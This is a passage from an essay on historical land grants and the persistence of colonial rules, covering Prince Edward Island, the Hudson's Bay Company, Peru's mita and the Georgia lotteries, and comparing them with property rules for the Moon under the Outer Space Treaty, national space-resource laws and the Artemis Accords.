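Charlotte Sulivan was awarded $81,500, or about $1.23 an acre, which was $6,000 less than an offer she had refused eight years before. The island's highest court threw out the award after she challenged it, but the Supreme Court of Canada restored it in January 1877. Chief Justice William Richards acknowledged that such laws can treat some owners harshly. He compared the act to land reform in Ireland and to the abolition of feudal land tenure in Lower Canada, and noted that laws of this kind generally rest on the principle of compensation.

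A critic in the UK Parliament argued in 1875 that no estate owner needed to be forced to sell. The island had spent £106,144 on estates between 1861 and 1871, only about 400,000 acres were left, and he thought the government would have bought those within a few years. He was probably too optimistic, because Sulivan and Robert Bruce Stewart, who owned the two largest remaining estates, had both refused to sell.

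The government made its last compulsory purchase in 1895, 128 years after the lottery. By then it had acquired about 844,000 acres, or 60% of the island. It resold nearly all of this land, mostly to the tenants, who paid for farms they or their parents had cleared.

### A company that owned a third of Canada

Charles II created the Hudson's Bay Company in May 1670 for his cousin Prince Rupert and 17 partners. One of them, Lord Ashley, was also a proprietor of Carolina, where the Fundamental Constitutions were less than a year old. The king gave the company all the land around the waters beyond Hudson Strait, "in whatsoever Latitude they shall be", although nobody in London knew how far inland that went. He excluded land that belonged to his own subjects or to those of any other Christian ruler, but he did not count the Indigenous nations who lived there as owners.

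The Hudson's Bay Company charter gave the company three kinds of power that governments usually keep apart. The company had a monopoly on trade. It owned the land, as its "true and absolute Lords and Proprietors", for a rent of two elks and two black beavers, due only when the monarch visited. As the government, it could make laws, try civil and criminal cases, arrest English intruders and make war on peoples who were not Christian. The inhabitants had no vote, while investors had one for every £100 they put in.

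The king also promised, for himself and his successors, not to let anyone else trade or live there without the company's consent. The company could therefore object to any change in its privileges. Pennsylvania's assembly, which settlers elected, had a similar power over its charter, but the company answered to its investors.

### The sale to Canada and the resistance at Red River

By the 1860s Canada wanted the territory, known as Rupert's Land, for farms and a railway to the Pacific. The company agreed to give up its rights in November 1869. Under the terms given in Justice Canada's *Rupert's Land and North-Western Territory*, Canada paid £300,000, and the company kept blocks of land around its trading posts, totalling up to 50,000 acres. For the next fifty years it could also claim one-twentieth of any land the government opened for settlement in the "fertile belt" of the prairies. Canada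 History Project's *Rupert's Land* puts this share at about 2.8 million hectares (7 million acres), nearly five times the area of Prince Edward Island.

The cash payment was worth about $1.46 million, 18 times what Charlotte Sulivan received for 66,000 acres. The company's share of the farmland was probably the more valuable part of the deal, because its value would rise as settlers arrived. Officials would choose the company's blocks by lot, so neither side could take all the best land. The company gave up its power to govern but remained one of the largest landowners on the prairies.

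None of the £300,000 went to the people who lived there. University of Saskatchewan's *Rupert's Land Transfer* notes that no one consulted the First Nations or the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, and that many of them were angry about the sale. Prime Minister John A. Macdonald told parliament in 1870 that the company had held full title to all the land, as the historian Ged Martin recounts in *How much did Canada 'pay' First Nations for the prairies?*

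The Métis at Red River, near present-day Winnipeg, did not accept that a company could sell their home. In late 1869 they turned back the governor Canada had sent, occupied the company's main fort in the area and formed a provisional government under Louis Riel. Canada postponed the transfer and negotiated. The territory became Canadian in July 1870, and part of it became the province of Manitoba. According to Omniatlas' *North America 1870*, this mostly satisfied the Métis. But Riel led another uprising farther west in 1885, and Canada hanged him for treason.

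Armed resistance won the Métis a province within months, whereas Prince Edward Island's tenants spent decades on petitions, elections and a rent strike. Unlike the tenants, the Métis had the advantage of acting before Canada took possession, when it had few means of enforcing its claim.

The company itself lasted much longer. In 1884 it had to ask Queen Victoria for a supplemental charter, partly because the original gave its governor no way to resign. By the 21st century it was a chain of department stores. It sought protection from its creditors in March 2025 and had closed its last stores by June. According to the encyclopedia entry *Hudson's Bay Company*, the company sold its brand to the retailer Canadian Tire and became 1242939 B.C. Unlimited Liability Co.

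In December 2025 a court let two of Canada's richest families buy the charter for $18 million, as Global News' *$18-million sale of HBC charter to Thomsons, Westons approved by court* (2025) reported. They donated it to three museums and an archive. CP24's *Public asked to shape future of Hudson's Bay royal charter* (2026) reports that these institutions are now consulting the public about access to the charter, beginning with Indigenous people. The first display is due in late 2027.

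### Why reform requires compensation

A government gives up little when it first grants land that few of its officials have seen. If it cancels the grant the next day, the recipient loses only what they hoped to gain. But once the recipient has sold the land, canceling the grant looks like theft, because the buyer paid a fair price and did nothing wrong.

Suppose a government gives a company exclusive use of a lunar ice field for free, and the company sells that right to a pension fund for $1 billion. If the government later cancels the right without compensation, the pensioners lose $1 billion. If it compensates the fund, taxpayers spend $1 billion to recover something their government gave away. The company keeps its profit either way, and the longer reform takes, the fewer original owners are left to hold responsible.

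Compensation also makes reform easier. Carnarvon defended the act of 1875 partly because it offered landlords fair payment, and the change came without an armed revolt like Rhode Island's in 1842. The price doesn't have to be whatever an owner demands, as Charlotte Sulivan's case shows. But someone must have the money to pay it. Prince Edward Island needed an advance from a much larger country that wanted it as a province, and a small settlement on Mars might not find such a partner.

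Enforcing the conditions early would have been cheaper. On Prince Edward Island, enforcement depended on someone choosing to confront the owners, and the governor who tried lost his job. If a right expired automatically unless its holder met the conditions, no one would have to confront the holder to enforce them. The conditions would also have to define settlement, since a company could send robots to dig on a lunar site and claim to be using it while keeping everyone else out.

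### Where the comparison with space fails

The most important difference is that people already lived on Prince Edward Island and in Rupert's Land. At a ceremony for the charter in Winnipeg in June 2026, Ovide Mercredi, a former national chief of the Assembly of First Nations, said that the king had granted these territories as if they were empty. "But our lands were not empty, our nations were here," he said (Bickis 2026, *HBC Royal Charter welcomed in ceremony at Manitoba Museum*). No known people live on the Moon or Mars, so a grant there would not repeat the gravest wrong in both histories, the dispossession of the inhabitants.

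The tenants' grievance could still arise in space. Most of them, or their parents, came to Prince Edward Island after the lottery and found that strangers already owned the land they would farm. Future residents of a lunar town could be in the same position, as could people who reached another star system after someone on Earth had allotted it. A bad grant may even be easier to approve if the place is empty, because no residents are there to resist it, as people in Rupert's Land did when they turned back the governor.

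Law and dependence on supplies also set space apart. Britain could grant land on the island because it claimed to rule it, but the Outer Space Treaty bars governments from claiming the Moon. Private rights there would have to rest on something weaker than a royal grant, such as a license or control of equipment. The island's tenants could grow their own food, so they could stop paying rent and wait. A landlord on Mars who supplied the tenants' air could end a rent strike without soldiers by threatening to cut it off.

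## Peru, the Congo and the Georgia land lotteries: measuring how long colonial rules last

The histories of Rhode Island and Prince Edward Island cannot show what would have happened under different founding rules, because each place had only one history. Economists try to get around this by finding a line on a map where a colonial rule stopped. If people on both sides were alike before the rule and differ now, the rule is a likely cause. Economists have used such lines in Peru, the Congo and Costa Rica, and in each place they found effects that outlasted the rule. In the American state of Georgia, two economists followed an effect until it disappeared, about 150 years after it began.

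### Forced labor in Peru

Spain ran a labor draft called the *mita* in Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. More than 200 Indigenous communities had to send one-seventh of their adult men to the silver mines of Potosí or the mercury mines of Huancavelica. Communities outside the draft's boundary owed no men. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Dell (2010) used this boundary to measure how the draft still affects the people who live there.

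Dell's method is called *regression discontinuity*. Suppose incomes rise gradually toward a city. Two villages on either side of a boundary will then differ slightly because one is closer to the city. The researcher estimates this gradual change and then checks for a sudden jump at the boundary. A jump suggests that the boundary itself matters, as long as nothing else changes abruptly there.

Much of the mita boundary does not meet this condition, because it follows the steep edge of the Andes, where altitude and ethnicity also change abruptly. Dell therefore used only a stretch in southern Peru where the land is equally high on both sides. She also left out the city of Cusco, which had been the Inca capital and probably owed some of its wealth to that. Spanish tax records from 1572, the year before the draft began, show that communities on the two sides of this stretch paid similar tribute.

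Dell measured living standards with a 2001 household survey and a 2005 census of schoolchildren's heights. Within 100 kilometers of the boundary, the survey covered 1,478 households and the census nearly 159,000 children aged six to nine. Households on the mita side consumed about 25% less. Stunting (being far shorter than normal for one's age) was about 6 percentage points more common there, in a region where 40% of children were stunted.

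The evidence for stunting is stronger than the evidence for consumption. When Dell controlled for location most flexibly, using longitude and latitude, the estimated gap in consumption stayed about as large but was no longer statistically significant. Eleven of her 12 main estimates for stunting were significant, though several only by a lenient standard.

Nobody enforced the mita after 1812, so something else must have sustained its effects into the 21st century. Dell first points to land ownership. Haciendas, or large estates, competed with the mines for workers, so Spanish officials discouraged them in mita districts and protected communal land instead. In 1689 the average mita district had one hacienda, about 11 fewer than Dell estimates it would have had without the draft. Peru abolished communal ownership soon after the draft ended but did not give peasants enforceable titles, and would-be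 landowners took much of their land through fraud and violence.

Outside the mita districts, hacienda owners had secure property and political connections, and they used both to get roads built. The government broke up the haciendas after 1969, but the roads are still there. Former mita districts have much sparser roads between towns, and their farmers are less likely to sell any of their crops.

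Dell compares peasants who lived under a hacienda owner with peasants whom nobody protected from the state, so she does not conclude that large estates are good for the poor in general. Small farmers with secure titles might have done better than either group. Migration could also explain part of the gap. Many people fled the draft in the 17th century, and if the strongest or most skilled were the most likely to leave, their descendants might be better off today for that reason. Dell did not have the data to test this.

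If Dell is right, a rule can keep shaping a place long after it expires, through what people built or failed to build while it was in force.

### Two company regimes

King Leopold II of Belgium acquired the Congo Free State as his personal colony in 1885. According to the economics site VoxEU, he promised in return to end the slave trade and keep the territory open to traders of every nationality. But he later granted private companies rubber concessions in the north of the colony. The companies relied on violence and on village chiefs they had won over or forced into service.

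Lowes and Montero (2021), in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, used the arbitrary borders of these concessions much as Dell used the mita boundary. They found that people from the former concessions have less education, less wealth and worse health. They then surveyed people near one of the old borders and ran experiments with them. Chiefs on the concession side provide fewer public goods, are more likely to have inherited their position and are less likely to have won an election. One plausible reason is that a chief backed by a company did not need the villagers' approval and could pass the position to a relative.

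People on the concession side are also more trusting, more cohesive and more supportive of sharing income. Families may have learned to rely on one another through shared hardship. Lowes and Montero's results suggest that a colonial regime can damage local institutions for a century without leaving people distrustful.

*Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development* (Méndez and Van Patten, 2022) found the opposite economic effect in Costa Rica, where the United Fruit Company, an American banana producer, held a large land concession from 1899 to 1984. Méndez and Van Patten compared households on either side of the concession's boundary in censuses from 1973 to 2011. Those on the company's side had higher living standards, and the advantage persisted.

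Both regimes gave a private company control of a large territory, though neither company's legal powers matched those of the Hudson's Bay Company in Rupert's Land. The main difference seems to be whether workers could leave. United Fruit's documents show that it worried about attracting and keeping enough workers, so it invested in schools and health care. Méndez and Van Patten found that it invested more where workers were more mobile. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they add that a dominant employer can leave an area worse off if its workers have few other options. In the Congo, the companies could use force instead of offering better conditions.

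The Costa Rican study is weaker evidence about persistence than the Congolese one. United Fruit was still operating at the time of the 1973 census, and by 2011 it had been gone for only 27 years. Former company towns could have kept their advantage that long just because the school buildings were still standing.

A company town on Mars would resemble both regimes in some ways. Recruits on Earth could refuse to go, so the company would have to promise decent conditions. Once they arrived, they could not quit and work for another employer nearby, and the planets line up well for a trip home only about every 26 months. Robots might matter even more than distance. United Fruit built clinics because it needed thousands of workers, and a company whose machines did most of the work would have much less reason to make its town pleasant.

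### Georgia's land lotteries

In the 1790s, decades after Georgia's trustees had given up their colony of small farmers, speculators bribed officials in two large land frauds. The state government then looked for a tamper-proof way to distribute land. In the first third of the 19th century it held eight lotteries and gave away nearly three-quarters of its territory, after expelling the Creek and Cherokee people who lived there.

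Before each lottery, surveyors divided the land into a grid of equal parcels. Officials then drew names from one barrel and parcels from another. In an area where people expected to find gold, the parcels were 40 acres. In the southeast they were 490 acres, to make up for the swamps, but the same grid continued west onto much better soil. Other areas had parcels of 160, 202.5 or 250 acres. Winners did not have to live on their land and could sell it immediately.

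The lotteries therefore make a good test of the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase. According to the theorem, if bargaining cost nothing, the initial allocation of land would not affect efficiency, because people would keep trading until the land was in its most valuable use. Coase stressed that bargaining usually does cost something. In *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem*, a 2012 working paper revised in 2014, Bleakley and Ferrie measured how long Georgians took to trade their way out of the surveyors' grid.

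The study began with old tax records. On one page from Lowndes County in 1830, ten years after the lottery there, 7 of 20 farms were still exactly 490 acres. Another nine were exact multiples or even fractions of 490. Two men named Folsom, apparently brothers, owned farms of odd sizes that added up to exactly 980 acres. In a district of Thomas County where two grids met, about four in ten parcels on each side were still their original size 34 years after the lottery.

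To measure the longer-run effect, Bleakley and Ferrie used census data on average farm size in each county. They compared the lottery counties with counties that had similar land but no lottery, up to 200 kilometers away in neighboring states and the older part of Georgia. As late as 1880, each extra acre in the original parcels was associated with about one extra acre in the average farm. By 1900 the effect had fallen to about half an acre. It was small but still detectable in 1930 and gone by the middle of the 20th century.

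The authors estimate that the wrong parcel sizes lowered the value of land in the lottery counties by about 20% in the late 19th century. By 1920 the loss was only a few percent.

#### Why trading took so long

An owner whose parcel is twice the ideal size can split it and sell half. Enlarging a farm slightly is much harder, because a farm works best as one piece of land and other people already own all the land next to it. Bleakley and Ferrie show why two neighbors may be unable to agree on any price. Suppose each farm is 10 acres too small, which reduces its profit by 100 units, and this loss grows with the square of the shortfall. If one farmer buys 10 acres from the other, the buyer's loss falls to zero, but the seller is now 20 acres short and loses 400. Before any payment, the buyer gains 100 and the seller loses a further 300, so no price would satisfy both.

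A better solution might be for several neighbors to buy out one farm and divide it. But the owner of that farm could hold out for most of the gain. Some owners could not be found, because farmers in this period often abandoned their land after a bad year while still legally owning it.

Software agents might make some of this easier on the Moon by finding absent owners and drafting contracts in seconds. But they would not stop the last owner on an ice field from demanding an enormous price, or help two neighbors who both need more land.

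The grid was probably not the main problem. Alabama and Florida also sold much of their land in square plots, but they sold it gradually, as buyers asked for it. In the parts of those states closest to Georgia, 20 years after the nearest Georgia lottery, buyers had taken at most two-fifths of the land they would eventually buy. It took about 50 years to reach four-fifths. For decades, a farmer who wanted more land could often buy an empty plot next door. Farm sizes there soon showed no trace of the plot sizes Georgia's surveyors would have used. Bleakley and Ferrie conclude that the difference between Georgia's lottery counties and all their neighbors was that every parcel in the lottery counties had an owner from the start. A lunar authority could apply this lesson by releasing a few sites at a time, even if it had already mapped them all.

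Legal limits on trade can matter as much as the first allocation. Around Palm Springs, California, the federal government divided land into a checkerboard, giving alternate squares to the Agua Caliente tribe and a non-Indian landowner. The tribe's land was subject to restrictions on selling, leasing and mortgaging, and hardly anyone built houses there, while many were built on the other squares. Turtle Talk's *Randall Akee on Checkerboarding and Coase* reports that after the government relaxed the restrictions in 1959, the number of homes and the value of property on tribal land caught up with those next door. A property regime that bans sales, perhaps to prevent speculation, could therefore preserve a poor first allocation for longer.

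#### What trade did not correct

The Georgia study is the best evidence that people can undo a first allocation of land, but it measures the size of farms, not who owned them. The census counted farms by operator, whether or not the operator owned the land. When a planter divided an estate among sharecroppers after the Civil War, the census recorded several small farms, although the planter still owned all the land. Some of the adjustment in farm size may therefore have come from renting land instead of selling it.

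Trade also did nothing for the Creek and the Cherokee, who had no parcels to bargain with. Markets can move land to whoever will pay most, but the money goes to whoever held the title first, as it did on Prince Edward Island. Later residents of the Moon may therefore be able to correct an inefficient first allocation by trading over several generations, but trade will probably leave any unfairness in place.

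### When unrelated maps look alike

The most famous study of colonial persistence compares whole countries. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued that Europeans built institutions that protected property where they could settle safely and institutions that extracted wealth where disease killed most settlers, and that both kinds persisted. They used historical death rates among settlers to estimate how much institutions affect incomes today.

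David Albouy challenged these death rates in a 2012 comment. He pointed out that 36 of the 64 countries in the sample had no rate of their own and were assigned rates from other countries. Some of the rates came from soldiers on campaign, who die at much higher rates than people living in peace, and others came from laborers or bishops. Once Albouy adjusted for these problems, the link between settler deaths and modern institutions was no longer reliable.

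Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied that same year that Albouy had thrown out almost 60% of their sample, including all of Latin America, despite good evidence about European deaths there. They also found that he had inconsistently decided which rates came from campaigns, and that their result became stronger when they limited the influence of the most extreme death rates. Their reply makes the result hard to dismiss completely. But a finding that depends on which 18th- and 19th-century death records one accepts is a weak basis for predictions about Mars.

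The economic historian Morgan Kelly has raised a problem that could affect even studies with perfect records. Neighboring places tend to resemble each other. Rich towns are usually near other rich towns, and towns that held many heresy trials in the Middle Ages were probably near others that did. If you map two things that cluster like this, the high values on one map will often line up by chance with the high values, or the low values, on the other. A standard statistical test may then show a strong connection between two unrelated things.

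Part of the trouble is that researchers treat their observations as independent. One simulation in *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise* (Kelly 2021) places made-up data at the locations of historical African peoples. Neighboring data points are so similar that only about one in nine adds useful information.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, scattered 250 imaginary towns across a square and created two unrelated maps, one for a "historical variable" and one for a "modern outcome". They then calculated the t-statistic, which is the size of an estimated effect divided by its standard error. Researchers usually call a result significant if the t-statistic is above about 2 in either direction, which should happen by chance about 5% of the time. With these unrelated maps it happened 38% of the time, and 8% of the results were above 4.

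Conley and Kelly then reexamined 30 published studies of historical persistence, using one leading result from each. Adding simple controls for geographic trends made 11 of the 30 results insignificant. When they also corrected for the similarity of neighbors, only two results were significant at the usual 5% level, and two more at 10%. In the earlier paper *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly had found that basic checks of this kind typically cut the estimated effects in 25 studies by more than half. The *Journal of International Economics* published Conley and Kelly's reassessment in 2025.

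Conley and Kelly's correction is strict, and a real effect can fail it. They acknowledge this, writing that history's legacy may be enormous or trivial, but "we just cannot tell with the data at hand." They also warn against judging a whole study by the failure of one result.

#### Which results survive

Dell's study was among the 20 that Kelly tested in 2021. Her design avoids some of the problem because she compares places close to a boundary and allows for gradual geographic trends. But she calculated her margins of error as if neighboring districts were independent, which Conley and Kelly consider unreliable. The 25% gap in consumption, which was already not statistically significant in her most flexible test, should therefore count as a rough estimate. Her account of how the effect lasted is more convincing than any single number, because the records of haciendas, the law on communal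 land and the map of roads are consistent with one another.

The same caution applies to the studies of the Congo and Costa Rica, which also compare neighboring places. But each study also draws on a separate source that supports the same explanation. Lowes and Montero asked villagers about their chiefs, and Méndez and Van Patten read the company's papers.

Georgia is the hardest case to explain as an accident of geography. Bleakley and Ferrie adjusted for the similarity of nearby counties using a method Timothy Conley devised in 1999, but Conley and Kelly have since found that it can be too lenient. The tax records are stronger evidence, because similar soil might explain farms of similar size but not farms of exactly 490 acres on one side of a surveyor's line and exactly 250 on the other.

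### Centuries of persistence

These studies cover different lengths of time. The Costa Rican data end 27 years after United Fruit left, and the Congolese data come from about a century after the rubber companies' rule. In Georgia the effect of the lotteries lasted about 150 years. Dell measured living standards more than 400 years after the mita began and almost 200 years after it ended.

Researchers need measurements from several dates to tell whether a gap is permanent or closing. Bleakley and Ferrie had the best series, with a census nearly every decade from 1850 to 1970. Dell's evidence is patchier, but it clearly shows that some of the mita's effects faded. Mita districts had lower literacy in 1876 and less schooling in 1940, but by 2001 there was little sign of a difference. The gap in the share of people living on haciendas was smaller in 1940 than in 1845. In 1989, voters in mita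 districts cast far more blank or spoiled ballots, as the Shining Path guerrillas had urged, but by 2002 that difference was gone.

Researchers are also more likely to study cases in which the past left a visible mark, and journals are more likely to publish them. Nobody knows how many colonial labor drafts and land grants left no trace after fifty years, so we cannot estimate from these cases how often a founding rule persists.

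Even four centuries is short compared with the millions of years that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider. During those centuries Peru won independence, peasants rebelled, and a reforming government abolished the haciendas. Georgia's farmers died or moved away, and their heirs sold the land. Colonial rules faded while people kept disrupting them, so data on those rules cannot show how long a rule would last if machines prevented the disruption.

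## The Outer Space Treaty and the laws on space resources

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no government can grant a company part of the Moon the way Charles II granted Rupert's Land to the Hudson's Bay Company. But a government can let a company land machines there, keep them in place indefinitely and object when a newcomer endangers them. Several governments also let their companies own whatever they dig up. Where the best sites are few and small, these permissions might give the first company to arrive lasting control without owning the land.

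### What the treaty lets an early arrival keep

The treaty opened for signature in January 1967 and took effect that October. According to the encyclopedia entry *Outer Space Treaty*, the treaty has 118 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. The United Nations (2002) reprinted the text in one volume with the four space treaties that followed it.

Article I makes space free for every state to explore and use, and guarantees "free access to all areas of celestial bodies". A company that wants to land at the lunar south pole therefore needs permission only from its own government. Latecomers have the same freedom, so a state that fenced off a crater would break the treaty. Article I also requires states to explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, but the treaty contains no procedure for sharing benefits.

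Article II sets out the rule of *non-appropriation*, under which no nation may acquire any part of outer space, the Moon or another celestial body by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". European powers often acquired land overseas by occupying it and waiting for other powers to accept the fact. Under Article II, a nation cannot acquire territory on the Moon this way, however long it keeps a base there.

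Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorize and continually supervise them. It makes no exception for machines that choose their own actions. If a company's autonomous rover drives through another operator's site, the company's government is responsible, even if no human chose the route. A government therefore always has a stake in the outcome when one of its companies is in a dispute on the Moon. Some argue that a private settlement would nevertheless escape Article II, a claim that SpaceX's planned cities on the Moon and Mars would test.

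Under Article VIII, a state keeps jurisdiction over any object on its registry and over the people aboard, and landing or building something on the Moon does not affect who owns it. American law would thus apply inside an American habitat, and Chinese law inside a Chinese one a kilometer away. As a base grew, one country's law would cover more of the places where people lived, although the ground outside would still belong to no one. Until residents wrote a founding charter, this imported law would govern much of what a charter would cover.

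Under Article IX, states must act with "due regard" for one another's interests. A state that has reason to believe its plans would cause "potentially harmful interference" with another state's activities must consult before going ahead, and a state that fears interference can request consultation. The treaty does not define harmful interference, require states to reach agreement, or provide a court to settle disputes. In practice this favors whoever reaches a site first, because newcomers have to check their plans against existing operations.

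Two more articles limit what an occupant can do. Article IV forbids military bases and weapons tests on the Moon. Article XII opens every lunar station to visitors from other member states, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. Those visitors could therefore insist on seeing a mine, but the article would not entitle them to use it.

Nelson and Schuman, in *Return to the Moon*, conclude that the treaty prohibits appropriation but in practice permits something close to it. They reason that occupying part of the surface cannot in itself be appropriation, because the treaty expects states to build stations and protects those stations from interference. They leave open how long an occupation could last before it became appropriation. The Apollo landers have stood on the Moon for more than fifty years without anyone calling their presence a territorial claim. But nobody else has wanted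 the ground under them, so they are a weak precedent for a ridge that several parties want to use.

### Changing the treaty or leaving it

Any party can propose an amendment under Article XV. Once a majority of the parties accepts it, which today means 60 states, it takes effect for those that accepted it. It binds each remaining party only when that party accepts it.

This threshold is far lower than the six-sevenths William Penn required in Pennsylvania, but meeting it achieves much less, because an amendment binds only the states that accept it. Suppose 100 parties adopted an amendment that limited any operator to 20 years at one lunar site, and the United States and China refused to join. The new rule would bind 100 countries, few of them with any prospect of a lunar base, but not the two with the leading programs. The parties have never amended the treaty.

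A state can also leave the treaty by giving one year's notice under Article XVI, though none has. Many lawyers think the non-appropriation rule would still bind a state that left, because nearly every government has treated it as law for decades, making it part of customary international law. A government might also hesitate to leave because its own bases would lose the treaty's protection. But a year is much less time than it takes to build a base, so a government with a valuable site to defend could leave before a new restriction took effect near it.

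A state can leave the Outer Space Treaty quite easily, unlike Rhode Island's mill towns, which could not escape their charter's allocation of legislative seats. It is harder to strengthen the treaty against the wishes of a state that already benefits from its current terms. The treaty has no scheduled review at which its members would have to reconsider it.

### The Moon Agreement and its unfinished regime

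Diplomats tried to settle more of the property rules in the Moon Agreement, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1979. Article 11 declares the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind" and bars any state, company or person from owning the surface, the subsurface or "natural resources in place". Building a station creates no right to the land. The agreement also covers the solar system's other bodies, except Earth.

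The Moon Agreement leaves the rules for mining to an international regime, which the parties promised to create once mining was "about to become feasible". The regime is to develop the resources safely, manage them rationally and share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that contributed to exploration. The interests of these two groups can conflict, and the agreement does not specify how to weigh them.

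The Moon Agreement contains some of the safeguards that the Outer Space Treaty lacks. A state may use only as much ground as its station needs, and it must report every year whether the station is still in use and whether its purpose has changed. The agreement took effect in 1984 and required the General Assembly to put a review on its agenda ten years later. Since 1989, one-third of the parties have also been able to request a review conference, which a majority must then approve. The General Assembly considered a review in 1994 but left the agreement unchanged, as few states cared enough about it to make use of the review clause.

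The Moon Agreement had 17 parties after Saudi Arabia withdrew in January 2024. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and France and India signed but did not ratify. In the United States, the L5 Society, a group of space settlement enthusiasts, lobbied the Senate against it. The group feared an authority like the one then being negotiated for deep seabed mining, which would make companies share their profits and technology. Investors would also have had to spend money before they knew the rules, which had not yet been written. The agreement offered little to countries without a space program because no major space power had joined it.

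American opposition has since hardened. In April 2020 President Donald Trump signed an executive order saying that the United States does not view space as a global commons and instructing the secretary of state to object to any attempt to treat the Moon Agreement as customary law. The agreement's promise of a mining regime still stands, but it binds almost none of the countries likely to mine in space.

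### Four national laws

In November 2015, without waiting for an international regime, the US Congress passed a law, codified at 51 U.S.C. 51303, under which an American citizen or company that recovers a space resource may "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" it. The right applies to resources *obtained*, so it begins when a company has collected ice, not when it finds a deposit. The company must also comply with the country's international obligations. Congress added that the United States was not asserting sovereignty over any celestial body or ownership of one.

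Luxembourg, which hoped to attract mining start-ups, followed in 2017. Article 1 of its law provides that space resources can be owned, and a company needs written government authorization for each mission. The United Arab Emirates passed a space law in 2019 that requires permits for extraction and leaves the conditions for owning and trading resources to the cabinet. Under Japan's 2021 act, a company submits a mining plan and, if the government approves it, owns what it extracts in accordance with the plan.

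In 2022, Japan issued the first license under its act to ispace, a Tokyo company that had agreed to collect a little lunar soil and sell it to NASA for $5,000. Bidders set their own prices, and one asked for only $1. NASA mainly wanted to set a precedent for buying lunar material. The first two ispace landers crashed, in 2023 and 2025.

None of these laws gives a company exclusive rights to a deposit. *Resource extraction in outer space*, a legal study, discusses two older American rules as possible models for space. Under the *right of capture*, a hunter owns an animal after catching it, and until then anyone else may chase it. Under the General Mining Law of 1872, a prospector who found valuable minerals on federal land could stake a claim and keep rivals out before digging. The four space laws resemble the right of capture. The United States owned the land it opened to prospectors in 1872.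 It does not own the Moon, so it could not easily offer anything like a mining claim there.

A company that spends years finding ice therefore has no legal right to stop a competitor from digging beside it. This gives the company good reason to arrive early, extract quickly and look for another way to keep competitors away.

### The Artemis Accords and safety zones

A *safety zone* could serve that purpose. The term comes from the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon that NASA and the State Department drew up with seven other governments. *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* lists the seven as Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The founders, who signed in October 2020, therefore included all four countries with the mining laws described above. *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*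 (Shaw, 2026) reports that Vietnam became the 78th signatory on October 28, 2026. Eighteen governments have joined since Portugal became the 60th in January.

The Artemis Accords are a political commitment, not a treaty. According to *Latvia and Jordan Join Artemis Accords* (2026), they cover only governments' civil space activities, which leaves out companies and national security. A government could still write the same terms into the licenses it issues to companies.

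The signatories of the Artemis Accords affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". They also agree to set up safety zones where an operation, or an accident during it, could reasonably interfere with someone else's. Inside the zone, others are asked to give notice and coordinate. The government responsible is supposed to base the zone's size on the nature of the operation, adjust it as conditions change and end the zone when the operation ends. The government must also respect free access, so a safety zone is not meant to work as a border.

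Under these limits, the operator's own government decides how large a zone is reasonable and when an operation has ended, and the Accords provide no outside body to overrule it. Some kind of zone is still needed to protect delicate equipment from nearby landings. When Apollo 12 landed about 160 meters from Surveyor 3, a robotic lander, its exhaust sandblasted the older spacecraft.

China has not signed the Accords and, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), leads the rival lunar station project with Russia and other partners. It still cooperates with some signatories, and its recent lunar missions have included instruments from France, Italy, Sweden and Switzerland. But if a Chinese lander were heading for the same ridge as an American mission, the American safety zone would be most likely to matter and would have the least support from the Accords.

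### Is owning the ice the same as owning the Moon?

Lawyers who think a company can own what it extracts start from the freedom to use space in Article I. They argue that this freedom would mean little if nobody could melt lunar ice and drink the water. They read Article II as applying only to places, so it no longer covers material once it has been removed from the ground. They point out that a fishing crew owns what it catches on the high seas, even though no state can own the seas themselves.

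Past practice also supports them. The United States kept 382 kilograms of rock and soil from the Apollo missions, and the Soviet Union kept the roughly 300 grams its robots brought back. In 1993 Sotheby's sold three tiny Soviet specimens to a private buyer for $442,500. Other governments did not treat any of this as appropriation. Even the Moon Agreement bars ownership only of resources "in place", which suggests that its drafters thought resources could become property once someone removed them.

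Opponents reply that the phrase "by any other means" is deliberately broad, and that a government cannot give its citizens title to something it has no right to own. They argue that when Congress promises an American company ownership of lunar ice, it is exercising authority over the Moon even if it disclaims sovereignty. Supporters answer that a government can recognize ownership without creating it, as it does with fish caught on the high seas.

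Unlike fish stocks, lunar ice does not replenish itself on any useful timescale, and the few hundred kilograms of scientific samples were too little to limit what others could take. A company that took 100 tons from a million-ton deposit would deprive other countries of almost nothing, but taking the whole deposit would exclude them as thoroughly as fencing it off. Free access to the site would then be of little use to them, and it is hard to see how emptying the deposit would serve the interests of all countries, as Article I requires.

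The argument for ownership is therefore strong for modest amounts and much weaker for a scarce deposit. The Accords' wording allows for this distinction, because extraction that is not *inherently* appropriation could still amount to it. Neither the Accords nor the four national laws specify how much extraction would count as appropriation.

What governments do may settle the matter over time, because lawyers interpreting a treaty give weight to later practice if it shows that the parties agree on what the treaty means. The Accords' 78 signatories are substantial evidence of agreement, but at least about 40 parties to the Outer Space Treaty have not signed. China is one of them, but it plans to build its lunar station with local materials, so it has little reason to oppose extraction itself. Governments seem more likely to argue over who gets the best deposits and who writes the rules than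 over whether anyone may own extracted water.

### The draft UN principles

The rival programs negotiate in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. Its working group on space resources has a five-year plan that runs to 2027, set out in UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*. The group is to recommend principles that the whole committee must approve by consensus, so any member can block them. If the committee approves them, the General Assembly may adopt them in a non-binding resolution.

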